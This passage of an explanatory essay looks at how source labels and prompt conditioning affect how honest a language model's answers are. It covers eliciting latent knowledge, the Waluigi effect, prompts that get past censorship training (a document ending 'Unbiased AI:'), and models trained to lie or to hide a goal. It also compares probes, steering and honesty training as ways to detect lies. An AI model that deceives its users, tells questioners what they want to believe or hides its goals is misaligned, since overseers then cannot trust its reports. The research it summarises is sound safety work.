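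Hubinger and colleagues point out that a web address is still only an observation, since someone can fake it or attach it to the wrong text. Gao and colleagues tested invented addresses that belonged to no website, and scores still rose slightly. To make addresses more trustworthy, Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers add the real date and address to all training text and publicly commit to never training on false ones. A made-up address in a prompt should then do no harm, because the training text would have contained only genuine ones. But a capable model may have learned that people put invented addresses in prompts, and could treat the address as invented. Hubinger and colleagues would place the tags at random points in each document, so that a researcher could also have the model fill in a tag and see which source it predicts.

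They also tested a label themselves. They gave text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", meaning the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The model wrote that there is no single solution. When they put "ARC Technical Report" in front, after the Alignment Research Center, the model wrote that the report presented a full solution and then described its contents in general terms.

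The label changed what the text claimed to be. Hubinger and colleagues note that nobody can tell from this whether the second text is the model's best attempt at a solution or only a prediction of an article that claims to have one. This example is also a single sample from a model further trained as an assistant, so it is more useful as an illustration of the problem than as a measurement of it.

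### What a model has worked out and what it writes

Even certainty about the source would not reveal what the model itself has worked out. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate this problem with the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions, and the system chooses the series whose predicted video looks best to people. A video may show the diamond in place only because a thief has tampered with the camera. To predict that video correctly, the model must have represented the tampering somewhere in its calculations, but people watching the video can't see it. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the model to report such facts.

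Christiano and colleagues show why a model may not learn to report what it knows when it is trained to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" in simple cases where people are sure of the answer. It could learn to translate its own calculations into words, as the developers want, or it could learn to work out what a person would conclude from the video and answer with that. Both models answer every simple question correctly, and they differ only when the video misleads people. If the people who write the training answers sometimes make mistakes, the model that imitates their conclusions fits the training data better.

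A source label changes whose writing the model predicts. "You are a physicist" may produce more accurate answers about physics than a forum label would, because physicists write more accurately about the subject. But the model is still predicting what a physicist would write, which matches what the model has learned only where the physicist is right.

### The source's mistakes come with its knowledge

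Suppose Wikipedia gives the wrong year for a battle and a history journal gives the right one. If a prompt asks for the year "according to Wikipedia", a model that has learned both should give the wrong year, and it will do so more reliably the better it follows the label.

The same limit applies to skill. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a model that predicts present-day text will not do a task better than anyone today plausibly could, even if it has the ability. A request for a brilliant proof by an average student should produce an average student's proof.

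The best reply is that the user can describe a source that is better than any real one. If models group reliable sources into a truthful persona, as Joshi and colleagues proposed, a label for one careful expert might draw on the whole group. Hubinger and colleagues consider a more ambitious prompt that asks for research from the year 2050.

Hubinger and colleagues tested future dates informally, with discouraging results. They had text-davinci-002, another OpenAI model from 2022, judge whether newspaper excerpts were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date. But it was erratic, and might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100. It also missed obvious clues, such as snow in New York in July. They conclude only weakly that models of that generation treated text about the future as fiction. They had planned to include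 an example of a future date improving the model's answers, but dropped it because the effect wasn't clearly real.

For ordinary questions the limit matters less, because some source in the training text usually has the answer. But the user has to name the right source, which takes some knowledge of who is reliable on the subject. For a user without that knowledge, "a careful expert" is a safer label, but it gives the model less information.

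### Praise is weak evidence and can suggest fiction

Anyone can write that a speaker is an expert, so the label doesn't guarantee correct answers. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, a 2023 essay by Cleo Nardo, states that praising a character in a prompt improves the model's answers only if characters described that way answer correctly more often on the internet.

The essay compares two prompts. In one, Alice is a smart, honest assistant in an Oxford library with access to an online encyclopaedia. In the other, Jane is perfectly honest, has an IQ of 9000 and uses a computer of unlimited power. Nardo expects the Jane prompt to produce worse answers because no factual text describes such a person. The model should therefore continue the prompt as fiction, probably bad fiction in which supposed geniuses make stupid mistakes when the plot requires it.

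Suppose a model gives equal weight to a factual text and a story before it reaches the phrase "an IQ of 9000". If that phrase is 50 times as common in stories, then by Bayes' rule the weight on a factual text falls from 50% to about 2%. Adding that every word is 100% true hardly helps, because storytellers write that too. Nardo explains that the model treats this assurance as part of the story, with no special authority over the rest.

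The essay's title refers to a more speculative idea. Rules often appear in texts where someone breaks them, and many stories pit a hero against an opposite character. So a prompt that insists a character never lies might make the model more likely to play a secret liar. Nardo supports this with theoretical arguments and reports of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot turning hostile, but does not test it in a controlled experiment.

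The experiments in earlier sections only partly support the warning about exaggeration. Zhou and colleagues' "expert on everything" did no better than a speaker addressing a five-year-old. But Kong and colleagues got good results with a maths teacher who "always teaches correctly", so strong praise doesn't always do harm. None of these experiments tested the warning directly by raising the level of praise step by step while keeping everything else the same.

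Hubinger and colleagues face a similar problem, since a document called "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" could be a serious book or an April Fools' joke. They suggest adding details to the prompt that would be less likely if the document were a joke, for example that it was online on several days other than 1 April, that independent experts had analysed it in detail and that reliable newspapers had reported on it. In an everyday prompt, this would mean replacing praise with features that reliable texts tend to have, such as precise references and a sober opening.

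This is a good reply to the objection, but the less likely the observations are in the real world, the more likely it is that someone invented them for a prompt. A model that infers this might predict the rest of the prompt instead of the document the user wanted.

### An assistant may treat the label as a request for style

The argument so far depends on treating the model as a predictor of documents, which describes a base model best. An instruction-tuned model already has a default speaker, and it may respond to "You are a physicist" by changing its tone and vocabulary while using the same knowledge. The experiments with expert roles mostly support this.

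Such a model can also respond to a role by commenting on it. In an example from *AntiPaSTO* (2026), a model judged whether to tell a white lie about being late for work. The score, which apparently measured how strongly the model favoured the lie, was 1.125 without a role, 0.125 when the prompt said to pretend to be an honest person, and 0.375 when it said to pretend to be a dishonest one. With the dishonest role, the model began its reasoning with "As a dishonest person, I might" and favoured the lie less than it did without a role. This single example shows only that a role can have the opposite of its intended effect.

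The default speaker doesn't always give the best answer the model has, although the objection assumes it does. When it doesn't, another speaker can be far more accurate. The clearest evidence comes from *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, which tested Chinese open models whose developers trained them to suppress facts about politically sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes state these facts correctly, so they have evidently learned them.

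The researchers asked each model 90 questions. In one method, they wrote the beginning of a document for the model to continue, instead of using the usual chat format. The document contained the question, an evasive answer from a "Chinese AI", and a statement that a more objective AI would answer differently. It ended with the words "Unbiased AI:".

With this document, the average honesty score of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model from 2025, rose from 15.3 to 82.6 out of 100. Another model assigned the scores, which reflect how accurate and complete the answers are. The share of DeepSeek-R1's responses that contradicted a known fact fell from 37.6% to 5.6%. For Qwen3.5-397B, a newer and very large model, the score rose from 27.1 to 75.6, and the share with a contradiction fell from 43.8% to 13.8%.

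We can't attribute the whole improvement to the source label "Unbiased AI", because the document also removed the conversation format, where the censorship training probably has most of its effect, and showed the model an answer to avoid. When the researchers kept that format and put 16 ordinary questions with correct answers before the sensitive one, DeepSeek scored 76.9 without any new speaker. Qwen3.5 scored only 50.5 that way, so the document may have contributed something more for that model. Testing the same document with a different name at the end would show how much the label itself matters.

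Most questions are not about subjects that developers have trained a model to avoid. Nothing comparable keeps the default speaker from giving a correct answer about mirrors or blood types, so switching to a new speaker can recover much less.

### A better answer and a better-sounding one

A user who needs the label doesn't know the right answer, so without an answer key they can easily mistake an expert tone for accuracy.

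The human-imitating model that Christiano and colleagues describe is the extreme form of this problem. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes an imaginary conversation with a model that always gives the answer its questioner is most likely to believe. When asked whether it is now completely honest, it answers yes. When asked for an important insight, it answers that the other side is to blame for all problems, and the questioner is delighted. A label such as "an honest expert" could make the problem worse by giving the questioner another reason to believe the answer.

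Users don't need to check every answer to rely on a label. They can test it on a few hundred questions with known answers and, if it clearly helps, use it on new ones. This works as long as the new questions are similar to the tested ones. It fails on questions so difficult that people can't tell whether the answers are right, which is where Christiano and colleagues expect trouble, because success on easier questions doesn't show that the model will answer the hard ones truthfully.

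A model can also partly check its own answers. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, the researchers showed the smaller Qwen models their own answers as if another model had written them and asked whether the answers were accurate. Qwen3 32B scored 86.3% and Qwen3 VL 8B scored 83.2%. These scores average the results for truthful and untruthful answers, so always giving the same verdict would score 50%. GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored American model, scored 91.8% and 96.3% respectively on the same answers.

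How the researchers presented the answer made a large difference. When they asked Qwen3 VL 8B directly whether its last response contained mistakes, it scored only 34.4%, and it reported mistakes more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. So it may help to ask a model about its answer as if someone else had written it. But the check isn't fully independent, because a model that has learned a misconception may both repeat it and judge it correct.

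### The case for careful conditioning

Hubinger and colleagues describe many ways conditioning can fail, but they recommend it as the safest known way to get human-level or slightly better work out of large language models. They are comparing it with other ways of using powerful models, some of which could be dangerous even if they gave more accurate answers.

Predicting text is a simple training objective, so they think training is relatively likely to produce a model that only predicts, and relatively unlikely to produce one that pursues its own aims while appearing to predict. We can then choose what such a model predicts, and they recommend predicting capable humans at work, because the range of things people write is fairly safe.

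This approach also doesn't require solving the problem of latent knowledge first. Choosing actions by how good the predicted video looks is dangerous if the camera can mislead. Reading a predicted research paper is less dangerous because people can examine its arguments before acting on them. Conditioning on observations is enough for this purpose if the observations make the right kind of author very likely.

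Their main worry is that the model will predict the wrong author. An exceptionally strong chess game almost certainly came from human players in 1990, but from a computer by 2022. Similarly, a prompt for extraordinarily good research may lead a model to predict the work of another AI system, whose aims may be harmful. A label that sets too high a standard could therefore make the answer less trustworthy as well as less accurate.

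Hubinger and colleagues' argument applies only partly to everyday source labels. It supports the idea that the description of an author matters, and that a plausible description is better than an extravagant one. It doesn't imply that "You are an expert" will improve a quiz score. The researchers think it plausible that many instruction-tuned models still work as predictors, but they are uncertain, especially about models trained on human ratings of their answers.

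### Prompts compared with more direct methods

If a label is indirect, a method that acts on the model itself might do better. Researchers can train the model further on examples of honest answers, add a signal to its activations while it writes (steering), or use probes to detect false statements. The most useful comparisons test these methods and a prompt on the same questions.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* did this with the two smaller Qwen models, choosing each model's system prompt by trying five candidates on ten separate questions. For Qwen3 VL 8B, the best was a source label, "You are a neutral encyclopedia", followed by a request for complete and accurate information. For Qwen3 32B, a plain instruction to be completely honest did better than prompts telling the model it was an encyclopaedia, an investigative journalist or an academic researcher.

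Each model answered every question ten times. The table shows the percentage of known facts that a model's answers stated correctly more often than they contradicted, and the percentage that they contradicted more often.

| Method | Qwen3 32B, stated | Qwen3 32B, contradicted | Qwen3 VL 8B, stated | Qwen3 VL 8B, contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 68.8 | 22.2 | 26.5 | 43.8 |
| Best system prompt | 76.1 | 19.6 | 26.9 | 42.0 |
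| Document ending in "Unbiased AI:" | 85.1 | 7.5 | 60.9 | 22.1 |
| 16 questions with correct answers | 85.9 | 8.3 | 49.7 | 37.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | 84.9 | 9.9 | 39.5 | 37.0 |
| Honesty training | 77.3 | 16.6 | 73.2 | 20.2 |

The encyclopaedia label had almost no effect on the share of facts that Qwen3 VL 8B stated, while honesty training nearly tripled it. The training examples were unrelated to China and showed a model admitting that it had deceptive instructions or had lied earlier, so the additional facts must have come from what Qwen already knew. However, part of the gain may come from weakening the censorship, since training on ordinary chat examples also made answers more truthful.

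The order is different on Qwen3 32B, where honesty training did hardly better than the instruction to be honest, and both did worse than steering. The two best results came from longer prompts, but each figure has a standard error of about three points, so the top three are hard to tell apart. A more direct method therefore does not always give a better result. The document method also had an advantage in this count because its much longer texts had more room to mention facts.

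In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) compared the same kinds of method on Claude models in five situations where the model gave false answers although it apparently knew the correct ones. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.7 correctly answered a neutral question about how to capture a WiFi password but chose the wrong option when the user said they wanted to steal a neighbour's. In three of the others, the researchers had trained the model to lie or withhold information.

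Without intervention, the models answered honestly 27% of the time on average. Training on examples of honesty, again unrelated to the tests, raised this to 52%, and combining that training with a prompt raised it to 65%. The prompt described an "honest-only" mode in which the text would reveal the model's true thoughts. Prompts alone and steering also helped, but less than training. One of training's largest advantages over prompting was on a model with a hidden goal, which was honest about the goal 36% of the time after training and 10% with prompting.

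Wang and colleagues also tried to make the label more reliable. They trained a model to be honest whenever the prompt contained the honest-only marker, hoping to create a separate speaker with all the assistant's knowledge and none of its dishonesty. This worked no better than honesty training without the marker. The model still sometimes lied in honest-only mode, and its ordinary answers became more honest too. The training seems to have changed the model as a whole and done little, if anything, to create a separate speaker that the label selects.

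Probes, which read a model's internal state, did not beat asking it questions either. On the Chinese models, probes recognised false answers with 71.3% accuracy for Qwen3 32B and 82.7% for Qwen3 VL 8B. Self-checks, measured in the same way, scored 86.3% and 83.2%. Wang and colleagues stopped working on probes after poor results in two of their situations. When they asked the models to judge their own statements, the average AUROC was 0.82, and honesty training with the honest-only prompt raised it to 0.88. Steered models scored 0.54, little better than chance. Wang and colleagues warn that probes and steering might do better with more development.

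All these figures measure honesty, meaning whether a model's answers match what it has apparently learned to be true. A model can be honest in this sense and still repeat a misconception. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty and accuracy separately, and found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. The gains from honesty training therefore can't show how well it would correct a mistake the model has learned. Joshi and colleagues' training of Alpaca on true answers is closer to that problem, but they didn't compare it with a source label.

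A model that says something false may not know better. Cooney, Africa and Irving show in *Did you lie?* that many models trained to lie do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. This doubt applies to three of the five situations Wang and colleagues studied. It applies less to the censored models, because they sometimes state the suppressed facts without any intervention.

Neither comparison included retrieval, which finds relevant documents and puts them in the prompt. In a direct test, one model would answer the same questions with "according to Wikipedia" in the prompt, with the relevant Wikipedia article, and with neither. The test would also treat questions the model can't answer from memory as a separate group, since only the article could help with those.
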